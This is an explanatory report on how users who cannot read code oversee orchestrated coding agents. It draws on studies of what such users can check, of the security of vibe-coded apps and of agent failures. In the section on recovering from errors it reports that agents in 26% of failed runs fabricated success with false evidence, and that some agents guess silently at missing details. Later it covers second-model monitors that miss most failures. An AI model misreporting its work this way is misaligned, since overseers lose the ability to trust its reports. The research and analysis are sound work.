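# Oversight of orchestrated coding agents by users who cannot check the code

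## How one agent directs others to build software for a user

People who cannot program now build software by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language. In many of these systems, one AI agent divides the request into smaller jobs, assigns them to other agents, and reports back when they have finished. The user remains responsible for the result. They set the goal, often approve a plan, and decide whether to release the software to customers. But overseeing work usually involves inspecting it, and these users cannot inspect code, so it is unclear how much control they have.

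The basic unit is the coding agent, an AI model that works on a programming task by repeatedly editing files, running commands and reading the results. The model starts from a text containing its instructions, the request and perhaps some existing files. It writes a command, such as one to change ten lines in a file or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the output to the text, which the model then uses to write the next command. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of a command. Unless someone has built in a separate check, that message alone determines when the task counts as finished. The full record of the agent's steps, including the commands and their output, is called its trajectory.

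The orchestrator is the agent that takes the user's request, splits it into subtasks, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. A worker is an agent that receives one of those subtasks, usually without seeing the rest of the conversation. In the usual layout, which engineers call hub-and-spoke, each worker communicates with the orchestrator and seldom or never with other workers. A handoff is the transfer of instructions to a worker, or of a result back to the orchestrator.

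Many people call this way of making software "vibe coding". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for telling a model what you want, accepting its code without reading it, and pasting in error messages until the program seems to work. Karpathy could have read the code and chose not to, whereas a non-expert user is someone who cannot judge code by reading it. That person may still have extensive domain expertise, which is knowledge of the work the software is for, such as bookkeeping or running a clinic.

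Several companies sell to users who cannot check the code. Replit (2026), which launched its coding agent in September 2024, describes its customers as founders whose ideas had stalled because building software used to take too much money and skill. In a talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, a Replit speaker said the company is building a coding agent for non-technical users. *Lovable*, an article by Stan (2026) for the news site The Next Web, reports that 80% of the builders on Lovable, a competitor of Replit, are non-technical by the company's own count. Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at Lovable, writes in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that users start 1.2 million new projects every week. Many of those are presumably never finished, but if even a small fraction are, the result is a lot of working software whose owners have never read the code. General chatbots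 have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's Sites feature lets ChatGPT users turn an idea into a web app, such as a project tracker or an internal portal, and share it by link.

### One request, step by step

For example, the owner of a physiotherapy clinic who has never programmed might want patients to book appointments online and receive an invoice after each visit. She describes this to one of these products in a sentence or two.

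The orchestrator looks at whatever already exists in the project and turns her sentence into a plan. It may ask questions first. How long is an appointment? Can a patient cancel the evening before? For the clinic, the plan assigns one worker to each of five parts:

- the database, which stores patients, appointments and payments
- the login, which controls who can see what
- the booking page
- the invoices
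- the tests, which are small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what it should do

These parts depend on one another. The booking page cannot save an appointment until the database has somewhere to put it, so the orchestrator starts the database worker first and holds the booking worker back. The login and the look of the booking page have less to do with each other, and two workers can build them at the same time. Engineers draw such a plan as a directed acyclic graph: each task is a point, an arrow runs from it to every task that has to wait for it, and no chain of arrows ever leads back to where it began. (If one did, two tasks would each be waiting for the other.)

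The orchestrator then writes each worker a brief, which states the goal, limits and acceptance conditions for its work. For invoices, the orchestrator might ask the worker to create an invoice whenever a therapist marks a visit as complete, take the amount from the clinic's price list, leave the booking page alone, and stop once a trial visit produces a correct invoice. The worker typically starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the owner's conversation with the orchestrator. Suppose the owner mentioned early in that conversation that some patients pay for ten sessions in advance. The invoice worker has that fact only if the orchestrator put it in the brief or the worker opens a file that contains it.

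Each worker then runs its own loop. The invoice worker opens the files the database worker left, writes some code, runs it, and gets an error because it used the wrong name for a database column. It corrects the name and runs the code again. It may try two ways of producing a printable invoice and abandon one. When it stops, it sends the orchestrator a short result, perhaps a paragraph on which files changed and which tests passed. It does not send its trajectory, which includes the error and any abandoned attempt.

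If the workers edited separate copies of the project, someone or something has to merge them into one version. If two workers changed the same lines, the copies conflict, and one change must be dropped or both must be rewritten. Changes to different lines can also be incompatible. For example, the booking page might treat prices as including tax while the invoice code adds tax on top, and a merge that only compares lines of text would not detect the problem.

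Last, the orchestrator writes the work report, its own account of what it did, what it checked and what now works. The owner reads that online booking and invoicing are ready, and she gets a link to try them. There were ten handoffs between her one-sentence request and that report, because the orchestrator sent each of the five workers a brief and each worker sent back a result. She may have seen none of them.

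### Why developers divide the work

For small jobs, one agent does everything in one long conversation, which is simpler. The main reason to divide larger jobs is the context window, the text a model can take in at once. Everything the agent reads and every output it gets back takes up room in the window, and quality can suffer well before it is full. OpenAI warns its users of "context pollution", in which noisy output buries the useful information, and of "context rot", a gradual decline in performance as less relevant detail fills the conversation. A worker keeps the clutter in its own window, which leaves room in the orchestrator's window for the requirements, the decisions and the final answer.

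The alternative is to condense the history as it grows, which products also do. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a developer can set a worker to condense its own history when it reaches a chosen length, from 100,000 to 1,000,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Condensing and delegating both replace a long record with a shorter one that a model wrote.

Dividing the work also saves time, since independent parts can proceed together, and it lets agents specialise. A developer can give one worker narrow instructions and a small set of tools, so that an agent looking for security problems cannot change files, and can run routine searches on a cheaper model. Factory, a company that sells coding agents and uses the words "orchestrator" and "worker", also argues for dividing the work because of incentives. It gives each role a single goal and designs the system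 so that nothing in the course of an agent's work pulls it away from that goal. Its orchestrator plans and steers but does not run the checks. The surrounding system brings in separate validators at set milestones.

A team of agents consumes more tokens than one agent on a similar job, because every worker uses the model and its tools separately. OpenAI advises starting with tasks that consist mostly of reading, such as exploration and testing, and being more careful when several agents write code at once, because their edits can conflict. Anthropic recommends staying in the main conversation when planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context. A booking system built from scratch for one clinic arguably fits that description, since the rules on prices and cancellations affect nearly every part of it.

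### What the products do in late 2026

By March 2026, several vendors had documented this pattern, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison described it as widely supported in coding agents (Willison, 2026). The products differ in how much the worker agents may do and how much of that work the user sees.

In Claude Code, a tool chiefly for developers, the main agent decides when to delegate by comparing the task with a short description of each available type of worker. A new worker gets a task message from the main agent, the project's standing instruction files and a few details about its environment. In its guidance for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic notes that this message is the only content the main agent passes down, so it should include file paths, error messages and earlier decisions. The exception is a "fork", a worker that inherits the whole conversation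 so far. By default, up to 20 workers can run at once, and they can start workers of their own, up to three layers below the main conversation. In the ordinary terminal version, only summaries from the top layer of workers return to the main conversation.

Claude Code's workers normally run in the background. When a worker needs permission, the user gets an approval prompt, which is a request to allow one particular action, such as running a command. The prompt appears in the main conversation and names the worker. Anthropic gives forks, but no other workers, the tool for asking the user a question. This affects escalation, in which an agent stops itself because it is unsure, blocked or outside its permissions. Without the tool, a worker with an unclear brief can either take the problem back to the agent above it or guess. After a worker finishes successfully, its entry disappears from the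 on-screen panel, but the user can still open its transcript from a task list for 30 seconds. The transcript then remains in a file, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days unless someone changes the setting.

OpenAI offers orchestration in Codex, its coding agent, and in ChatGPT Work, which serves a broader public. Both start workers in parallel, wait for them to finish and merge their results into one response. During 2026, OpenAI loosened the rule on who starts the workers. According to the June version of *Subagents*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, Codex delegated only when the user explicitly asked. By September, ChatGPT at its highest setting, Ultra, could delegate without being asked when parallel work was likely to be clearly faster or better. In the web version of ChatGPT Work, a side panel lists the workers and lets the user open the results of those that have finished,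 but it has no control for stopping or redirecting an individual worker.

Replit is the closest match for the clinic owner. Its agent can split a request into tasks and write a plan for each, including what "done" will look like. The owner can read these plans, then accept them or ask for changes. This is a checkpoint, a planned point where work stops until a person answers. Each task then runs in its own copy of the project, and tasks that depend on others wait for those to finish. Replit runs one task at a time on its Core plan, up to 10 on Pro and up to 64 on Enterprise. When a task is ready, the owner sees a work log, test results and a live preview, and can apply the changes to her main version or dismiss them. If changes from several tasks conflict, the agent resolves the conflict automatically.

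In *Agent 4*, Replit engineers Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which a central planning agent examines the existing code, interviews the user and draws up a graph of tasks. Each task agent gets a complete copy of the application, including its database and settings. Before a merge, the system checks that the pieces of code pass each other the right kinds of data, replays earlier tests in a browser and runs an automated code review. The system takes these precautions, according to Zhong and colleagues, because conflicts, duplicated work and inconsistencies in meaning are a particular problem on platforms where people describe what they want in natural language, as non-expert users do, instead of writing a formal specification.

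The user delegates even more with Missions, which Replit (2026) launched in November. She states an outcome, a budget and some boundaries, and answers questions about what would count as success. A "swarm" of agents then plans, builds and tests software to achieve that outcome. In Replit's own demonstration, the swarm built an internal monitoring platform in two days within a $3,000 budget.

Lovable is more cautious and lets only the main agent edit code. Its workers can search the project, read files and review work, so they cannot make conflicting changes at the same time. The main agent must still hand off tasks, and each worker starts with fresh context and only a "task briefing". Users can click on a worker to see which files it inspected and what it found. They can also choose a Plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan for them to edit and approve before building starts. In a building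 task, however, the main agent may use the workers' findings without summarizing them separately for the user.

All of these products keep some record that a determined user could open, but the clinic owner would still have difficulty checking the work. She did not watch it, as much of it happened in the background and in several places at once, and she could not have judged it if she had. She would know at once that a first appointment needs more than 20 minutes, but she could not tell from a page of database commands whether one patient can open another patient's invoices. At the end she receives a summary, which the orchestrator wrote largely from its workers' summaries.

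## What a user who cannot read code is able to check

The clinic owner can test her booking system by booking an appointment under a made-up name, seeing whether it turns up in the diary, marking it as complete and comparing the invoice with her price list. None of this takes any programming, and she is probably a better judge of these parts than a programmer would be, because she knows what the right answer is. But she can only check what appears on the screen this way, and some of what she needs from the software doesn't appear there.

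### What shows on the screen and what does not

| What the clinic needs | Can the owner check it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| A booking appears in the diary at the right time | Yes | She makes one and looks |
| The invoice total is right | Yes | She compares it with a total she worked out by hand |
| A patient who paid for ten sessions in advance gets no second bill | Yes, if she thinks of it | She has to invent such a patient and run a visit through |
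| Bookings are still there tomorrow | Yes, if she thinks of it | She reloads the page, or logs in on another device |
| Old rules still hold after a new feature | Yes, with patience | She repeats her earlier trials after every change |
| Two patients cannot take the same slot at the same moment | Hardly | The fault depends on split-second timing |
| One patient cannot open another's invoices | Only in part | A page can hide an invoice that the server would still send |
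| Outsiders cannot get at patient records | No | An open route looks the same on screen as a closed one |
| Another programmer could change the software later | No | This depends on how the code is organised |

A week of careful trials can miss a fault such as double booking. Before the software saves an appointment, it checks whether the slot is free. If two patients press the button at nearly the same time, the software may check the slot for the second patient before it has saved the first patient's booking. It then finds the slot free both times and saves both bookings. Programmers usually prevent this by making the database refuse a second booking for the same slot, but the owner, testing alone, would see the same page with or without that protection.

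When a patient logs in and sees only his own invoices, the server may be refusing to send him anyone else's, or the page may just not list them. In the second case, he could read a stranger's bill by changing the invoice number in the web address from 1041 to 1042. The owner could try this herself if somebody told her to. She would have found a serious fault if it worked, but a failed attempt would rule out only one of many ways to reach other patients' invoices.

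Poorly organised code can stay hidden the longest, because it does no harm until someone has to change it. Even then, the owner would notice only that changes take longer or break other things, and she might well think this is because the changes are difficult.

A non-expert user could gain most from checking the items in the middle rows of the table. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent behavioral failures" in *FlowCheck* for faults in a program that runs and looks right but doesn't do what the user expects. Their example is a shop page that displays "Discount applied!" but leaves the total unchanged. To see how often such faults occur, they had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four small web applications in four scripted stages, then compared the results by hand with expectations written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one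 in every application and from every system.

Several of these failures would worry a clinic. Lovable's scheduling application lost its whole schedule when the user reloaded the page. All three systems built an image gallery that saved favourites by their position in the list, so after a reload the favourites could point to different pictures. All three also dropped earlier rules while carrying out later requests. For example, the scheduler limited each speaker to one slot, but that rule disappeared when a later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot.

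A person who knew what to expect could notice all of these without opening the code, but it is hard to know when to look. Someone who has just asked for shared slots will naturally try them out, and has no reason to test a rule that worked the week before. Vir and colleagues wrote down their expectations before any code existed, which most users presumably don't do.

Patient testing by a non-programmer can still do much to produce a working application. In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), a non-developer and a developer, working in Romanian, tested and repaired a medium-sized database application, with the non-developer doing about 80% of the work. They report that the final application was satisfactory and bug-free. Google's tool made design and coding errors along the way, although it displayed a claim with every new version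 that the code was verified. However, this was only one application, the team included a developer, and "bug-free" can only mean free of the bugs that their testing could reveal.

### How people say they check

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) asked 162 people who make software by vibe coding how they work. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and formed three groups of 54. The non-developers had no formal training or professional experience in programming. The novices had done some tutorials, coursework or small projects, and the professionals wrote or reviewed code as part of their work or research. Participants answered most questions by rating their agreement with a statement on a scale from 1 to 5.

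The groups tended to agree that AI-written code is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and that it can look correct while behaving incorrectly. No difference between the groups on these questions was statistically significant. So the non-developers do not seem naive about the code. However, these were general statements, and Fawzy and colleagues point out that similar answers need not reflect an equally deep understanding of, say, security risks.

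People varied more in what they do about the flaws. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often", also at about 45%. Non-developers' answers were spread more evenly over the lower frequencies, and theirs was the only group in which anyone answered "never".

When an error came up, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of looking for the cause themselves (median answers of 4 and 3). The gap was wider for giving up because they could not understand the code, with medians of 4 for non-developers, 3 for novices and 2 for professionals. The groups' answers overlapped, and group membership accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers on asking again and 7% on giving up.

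Most people, including professionals, also judge software by whether it runs. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review by the same three researchers, calls the habit of treating a successful run as proof that the code is correct "run-and-see validation". In the survey, all three groups had a median of 4 both for usually running the code once to see if it works and for testing or reviewing code carefully before use. For someone who cannot read code, careful testing presumably means running the program more and watching the results, whereas a professional can also read the code.

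When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without AI, a person's group no longer predicted any of the three behaviours. People who coded more without AI checked more often and reprompted less. That is not encouraging for the clinic owner, because 46% of the non-developers said they never code without AI.

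The survey is a limited guide to her situation. It relies on self-reports, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. It also provides little evidence about agents that build whole applications. Of the 54 non-developers, 78% used ChatGPT, while only three people used Claude and one used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Only 17% used vibe coding for production work in their jobs, so for many of them a skipped check may have done little harm.

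### What happens when non-programmers look for errors

If the clinic owner decided to check everything, she might ask for a plain-language explanation of the code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well that works for ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science. They gave the participants eight analyses of sales data from an imaginary television company, for which an AI model had written and run the code. The participants saw only an explanation of the method and the results, and had to list anything wrong or missing.

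The conditions were favourable. The researchers corrected by hand any explanations that did not match the code. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the participants did not detect any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. They were better at spotting a wrong step than at noticing that a step was missing. One task was to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model had tried only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. In another task, the model explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants did not catch this, though seasonal sales are basic knowledge in marketing.

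Layout made some difference. Virk and Liu recruited 18 more people and set out the method as separate steps. Eight of the nine who saw the pricing task in that form caught the flaw. When they also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine caught it, although the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. With groups this small, either result could be partly luck.

The study covered data analysis and used Llama 3.1, which is now an old model. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the study tested the readers, and there is no obvious reason why they would have improved since. They had trouble using knowledge they already had when it was part of an account of someone else's technical method. Several asked for charts and concrete results instead. The clinic owner can check the software better by comparing an invoice with the right total than by reading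 a paragraph on how the software calculates invoices.

Learning a little programming would not quickly solve the problem. The students in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) had started to program, but they too struggled to understand AI-written code. Seven of them, about 22%, had trouble with basic programming concepts. One student mistook a function that calls itself, a standard technique, for an error.

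Users may therefore get advice they are unable to follow. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide for people much like the clinic owner, says that anyone who builds software with a general chatbot must check all the code for errors and security flaws. It describes platforms that handle everything from design to hosting as the best choice for beginners, and says they offer some ways to check safety mechanisms, depending on the platform.

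### Whether knowing the work makes up for not knowing the code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a much larger study, has more hopeful results. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read the transcripts and could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. On a looser measure that also counts partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%.

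Expertise in the task made a bigger difference. The model rated each user from novice to expert by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software, Anthropic found that novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

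This fits the upper half of the table quite well. A physiotherapist who knows that a first appointment takes longer, and that some patients have paid in advance, can give better instructions and will recognise a wrong result. But the comparison of occupations doesn't show that people who cannot read code do nearly as well as people who can. A biologist or financial analyst may program every week without holding a software job, and Claude Code is mainly a tool for developers, so people in other occupations who use it are probably more technical than most. The expertise rating can also include knowledge of the code, as it does in one of Anthropic's examples of an expert session. The rating and the judgement of success both came from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

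Some evidence also suggests that programming knowledge still helps. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) tested people mainly on applications with a visible interface, because vibe coding is widely used to make these. Users can often judge such applications easily, even when they would find them hard to build. Even so, computer science achievement predicted how well people did.

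Anthropic's definition of success matters just as much for the clinic owner. A model first classified each transcript by whether the user had achieved their goal. Verified success also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved version of the code) or explicit confirmation from the user. Anthropic did not observe what happened to the software afterwards.

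Each kind of evidence can be present even when the software is unsafe. A commit shows only that someone saved the work. Passing tests show only that the software behaved correctly in the cases tested. The user's confirmation reflects only what the user could see. If the owner tried the booking page, thanked Claude and closed the session, the session could count as a verified success even if every patient's invoices were open to the public.

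### Code that works and code that is secure

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often working code is also secure. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from real open-source projects. For each, they found a feature that human programmers had once written with a security flaw and later repaired. They went back to the version before the repair, removed the feature, and asked a coding agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the flaw. Then they ran two sets of tests, one to check whether the feature worked and one to check whether the old flaw was back.

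In one task, the agent had to write the part of a login system that compares a password with the stored one. The safe version does an extra calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version skipped this calculation and responded to such attempts immediately. An attacker who measured the response times could work out which usernames exist and target those people. Anyone trying the login page would miss the problem, because the right password would still let people in and a wrong one would not.

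Claude 4 Sonnet, running in an agent framework called SWE-agent, did best on the functional tests. It produced working code for 57% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%, so 79% of the working solutions were insecure. These agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues also told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose only to 15.1%, and the share with working code fell slightly.

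Those models date from 2025, and newer ones do better. Endor Labs, which sells software security products, runs its own version of SusVibes on new models as they come out. In March 2026, the functional scores had risen a long way but the security scores had not. By September both had improved, according to a post on the company's blog, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

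| Agent and model | Reported by | Works | Works and is secure | Working solutions that still had the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | Endor Labs, March 2026 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Haynes, September 2026 | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | Haynes, September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
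| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Haynes, September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | Haynes, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Endor Labs gives no credit when a model remembered or looked up the original repair, and leaves out tasks whose security tests demand details that nobody could be expected to guess. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs checking. The improvement during 2026 is still large, but in September slightly more than half of the working solutions from the best systems contained the flaw. Someone who judges software by whether it works has fewer warning signs with a better model. Fable 5.1 produced far fewer broken features for a tester to notice than Claude 4 Sonnet did, but most of its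 working features still had a security flaw.

Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had already gotten wrong, so these tasks are riskier than average. The results therefore don't show that more than half of all features in the clinic's software would be insecure. However, the security tests in each task check for one known flaw, and a solution that passes them may have others.

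The clinic's software is also new, whereas SusVibes tasks add to large existing projects. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a fairly small model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on both kinds of work. About 55% of its working solutions were secure when it wrote the server side of a web application from scratch, compared with about 23% when it added features to existing projects. The higher rate is more relevant to a new booking system, at least until the owner starts asking for additions.

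Deployed applications are even closer to her case. According to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), 91% of the deployed vibe-coded applications in the study had at least one vulnerability, and about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. They were concentrated in access control (who may open what), authentication (how the software establishes who someone is) and injection (an attacker types a command into a form and the software runs it). All of these belong in the lower half of the table. A booking page could take bookings for years with any of these flaws without the owner noticing the flaw.

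To find out why agents leave such flaws in working code, Wang and colleagues compared the trajectories of Qwen and the more secure GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks where both had produced code that worked. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for security needs that the request implied but did not state. It tended to stop once the functional tests passed, which is roughly run-and-see validation by the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's security advantage tended to be larger on tasks where it did more security planning (correlation of 0.50) and wrote more protective code (0.65). The correlation with security testing was only 0.19, so an agent's report that it ran some security tests is not much reassurance.

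The clinic owner could state some of these needs herself. She knows that patient records are confidential, so she can write that no patient may see another's invoices, even if she doesn't know how a server would enforce it. But she is unlikely to think of asking that all failed logins take the same time.

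## How a coding agent's early mistake takes hold before anyone can see it

The clinic owner first sees her software when the agents have finished it, and a mistake that spoils a feature may have been made many steps earlier. For example, the worker agent building the invoice feature might assume in its first few steps that every price in the database already includes tax, and build everything else on that. Nothing would look wrong until someone compared an invoice with the price list.

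*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that built SusVibes) is the most detailed study of how such mistakes develop, though its agents worked without an orchestrator. It examined 1,794 trajectories from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task has written instructions, and the agent passes only if the computer's final state satisfies a set of tests. The runs combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three scaffolds (the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the output). In total, 1,184 runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an account of each failure, and two people then read the whole trajectory and decided on the labels.

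### When a run goes wrong

The annotators marked three steps in each failed run:

- The decisive error is the mistake that, looking back, determined that the run would fail. The median was step 7.
- The point of no recovery is the step after which the agent never got back on course. The median was about step 12.
- The first visible sign is the first output showing that something is wrong. The median was about step 16, in the runs that had such a sign at all.

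The median failed run had 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came in the first quarter or so.

When Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in each run separately, the median was one step, so it would be misleading to subtract 7 from 12 and conclude that an agent has about five steps to correct itself. There was no gap in 39% of the failed runs, while in 239 runs, about a fifth, it was longer than ten steps. "No recovery" means only that the annotators saw no successful correction afterwards, and they could not know whether one was still possible.

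In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, which is a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was setting up the site in the wrong folder, and it never checked its location again. It then wrote every page of the site over 16 steps without an error, because web pages can be created in any folder, so anyone watching would have seen steady progress for most of the run. At step 23, it tried to record the finished site in Git and got the message that the folder was not a repository.

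Identifying the decisive error in a failed run takes judgement, and a reader who knows how the run ended may pick the wrong step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to measure which step was decisive. They took failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized 2026 model, on bug-fixing tasks. For a given step, they rebuilt the exact state of the computer and let the agent continue from there, usually between 8 and 32 times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. A step's damage is V(t − 1) − V(t), and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. In one run, the estimated chance fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when the agent ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the program.

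Across 47 failed runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through, close to what Zhao and colleagues found by reading. It was close to zero a median of six steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first change to a file. So the runs were often going wrong while the agent was still looking around, before there was new code to review.

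The evidence for a single decisive error is weaker. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, with no one step accounting for half of the loss. Shen and colleagues also had four AI models mark the first mistake in each run. At about two-thirds of the marked steps they tested, the chance of success had not fallen at all. A human annotator did only a little better, with no drop at 5 of 10 tested steps. Zhao's annotators had a somewhat different task, which was to find the error that decided the outcome, but "step 7" is still probably best read as "early". Shen and colleagues' sample is also narrow, because they could only use tasks that the agent solved some of the time.

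### What the agents got wrong

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed, or could easily have got it, and misused it. The first five rows of the table make up that group. The clinic examples are invented.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs | What it could look like at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
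| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% | The worker assumes that all prices include tax |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% | It changes the booking page after being told to leave it alone |
| Misreading output | 4.4% | It reads "0 tests run" as "0 tests failed" |
| Carrying on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% | A trial invoice has the wrong total, and it moves on |
| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% | It deletes a database column without looking at what uses it |
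| Lacking knowledge | 24.0% | It doesn't know how the payment service reports a refund |
| Choosing a sound approach but failing to carry it out | 8.8% | Its protection against double booking has a bug |
| An outside obstacle | 8.8% | The payment service is down |
| Other | 0.6% | |

The misuse of available information was the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%.

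An unchecked assumption can also undermine the agent's later checks. In another run, an agent had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It tried to use "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message that sudo was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, but the message meant only that sudo wasn't installed, and the agent was apparently already working as the administrator. It created the folder somewhere else, set up the access rules and then checked them. The rules were all correct, but the folder was in the wrong place.

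The clinic owner could easily read "access rules checked" in a work report and feel reassured. The check took place and its result was accurate, but it relied on the same false assumption as the work.

### Recovering from an error, or covering it up

Agents can recover from errors, and did so at least once in 71% of the successful runs. Visible warnings appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agent acted on at least one before the point of no recovery in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Part of that difference comes from sorting runs by outcome, since a run is likely to succeed if the agent heeds a warning and fixes the problem. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

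Only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly after the point of no recovery. In another 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In a further 28%, it mainly ran checks that could no longer change the result. Both the repairs and the checks would look like diligent work to someone who cannot read the commands.

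In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated success at some point, claiming a result and backing it with false evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, with the median start at that point. Fabrication therefore seems to be mostly a response to a run that has already failed, and rarely the cause of the failure. A later section covers how often fabrication appears in the final report.

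Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend heavily on the feedback it gets from the computer. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs of three kinds. On software repair tasks, the agents' reasoning missed the first mistake in 76% of cases, but they solved 72% of the tasks because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. On terminal tasks, they usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%, because they got less useful feedback from the computer. Mistakes also tended to follow one another. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5% and 58%.

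The terminal runs come largely from *CodeTracer* (2026), the same collection that supplied 71% of the runs in *Failure as a Process*, so the two studies are not independent. The contrast between the two kinds of task is still useful for the clinic. If the invoice worker uses the wrong name for a database column, it gets an error message at once. If it wrongly assumes that every patient pays after each visit, the code still runs and the worker gets no error message. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

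### Whether a second model could raise the alarm

An obvious remedy is to have another model watch the agent and stop it when it goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor on 600 runs, half of which had failed. They cut each run off at several points. The monitor read the steps up to the cut, without knowing how the run ended, and judged whether the run was already past recovery.

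When the monitor flagged a run as failing, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed most failures. It flagged 18.2% of the runs that were past recovery when given only the task name, and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they were past recovery.

The requirements helped most where the agent's behaviour looked normal:

| Cause of failure | Flagged with the task name only | Flagged with the requirements too |
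|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of knowledge or skill | 12% | 30% |
| Outside obstacle | 38% | 42% |

Only someone who knows what a requirement was can see that the agent ignored it, whereas an outside obstacle produces error messages that any observer can see.

That is a problem for the clinic owner, who may never have stated her requirements. In this experiment, the agents always had full written instructions, though the monitor sometimes did not. If she never mentioned the patients who pay in advance, the invoice worker would bill them after every visit, and a monitor that compared its work with the brief would find nothing wrong. The study would not count this mistake as a neglected requirement, because that category covers only written requirements. Zhao and colleagues did not test incomplete requests, but it seems safe to infer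 that monitoring would work worse for her than the 28.8% they reported.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent 2,208 variants of instructions for managing live computer systems. They concluded that missing details mainly led the agents to guess, and much less often to fail. When an agent guesses, the user gets a finished result and no sign that there was a choice to make. Some newer models do look for problems the user hasn't mentioned. According to *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on game development, Claude Opus 5 does this by default, while GPT-5.6 Sol often stops once it has dealt with the problems it was told about. Looking further could help with a bug that anyone would recognise as a bug, but it is less likely to help with the clinic's prepaid sessions if nothing in the project mentions them.

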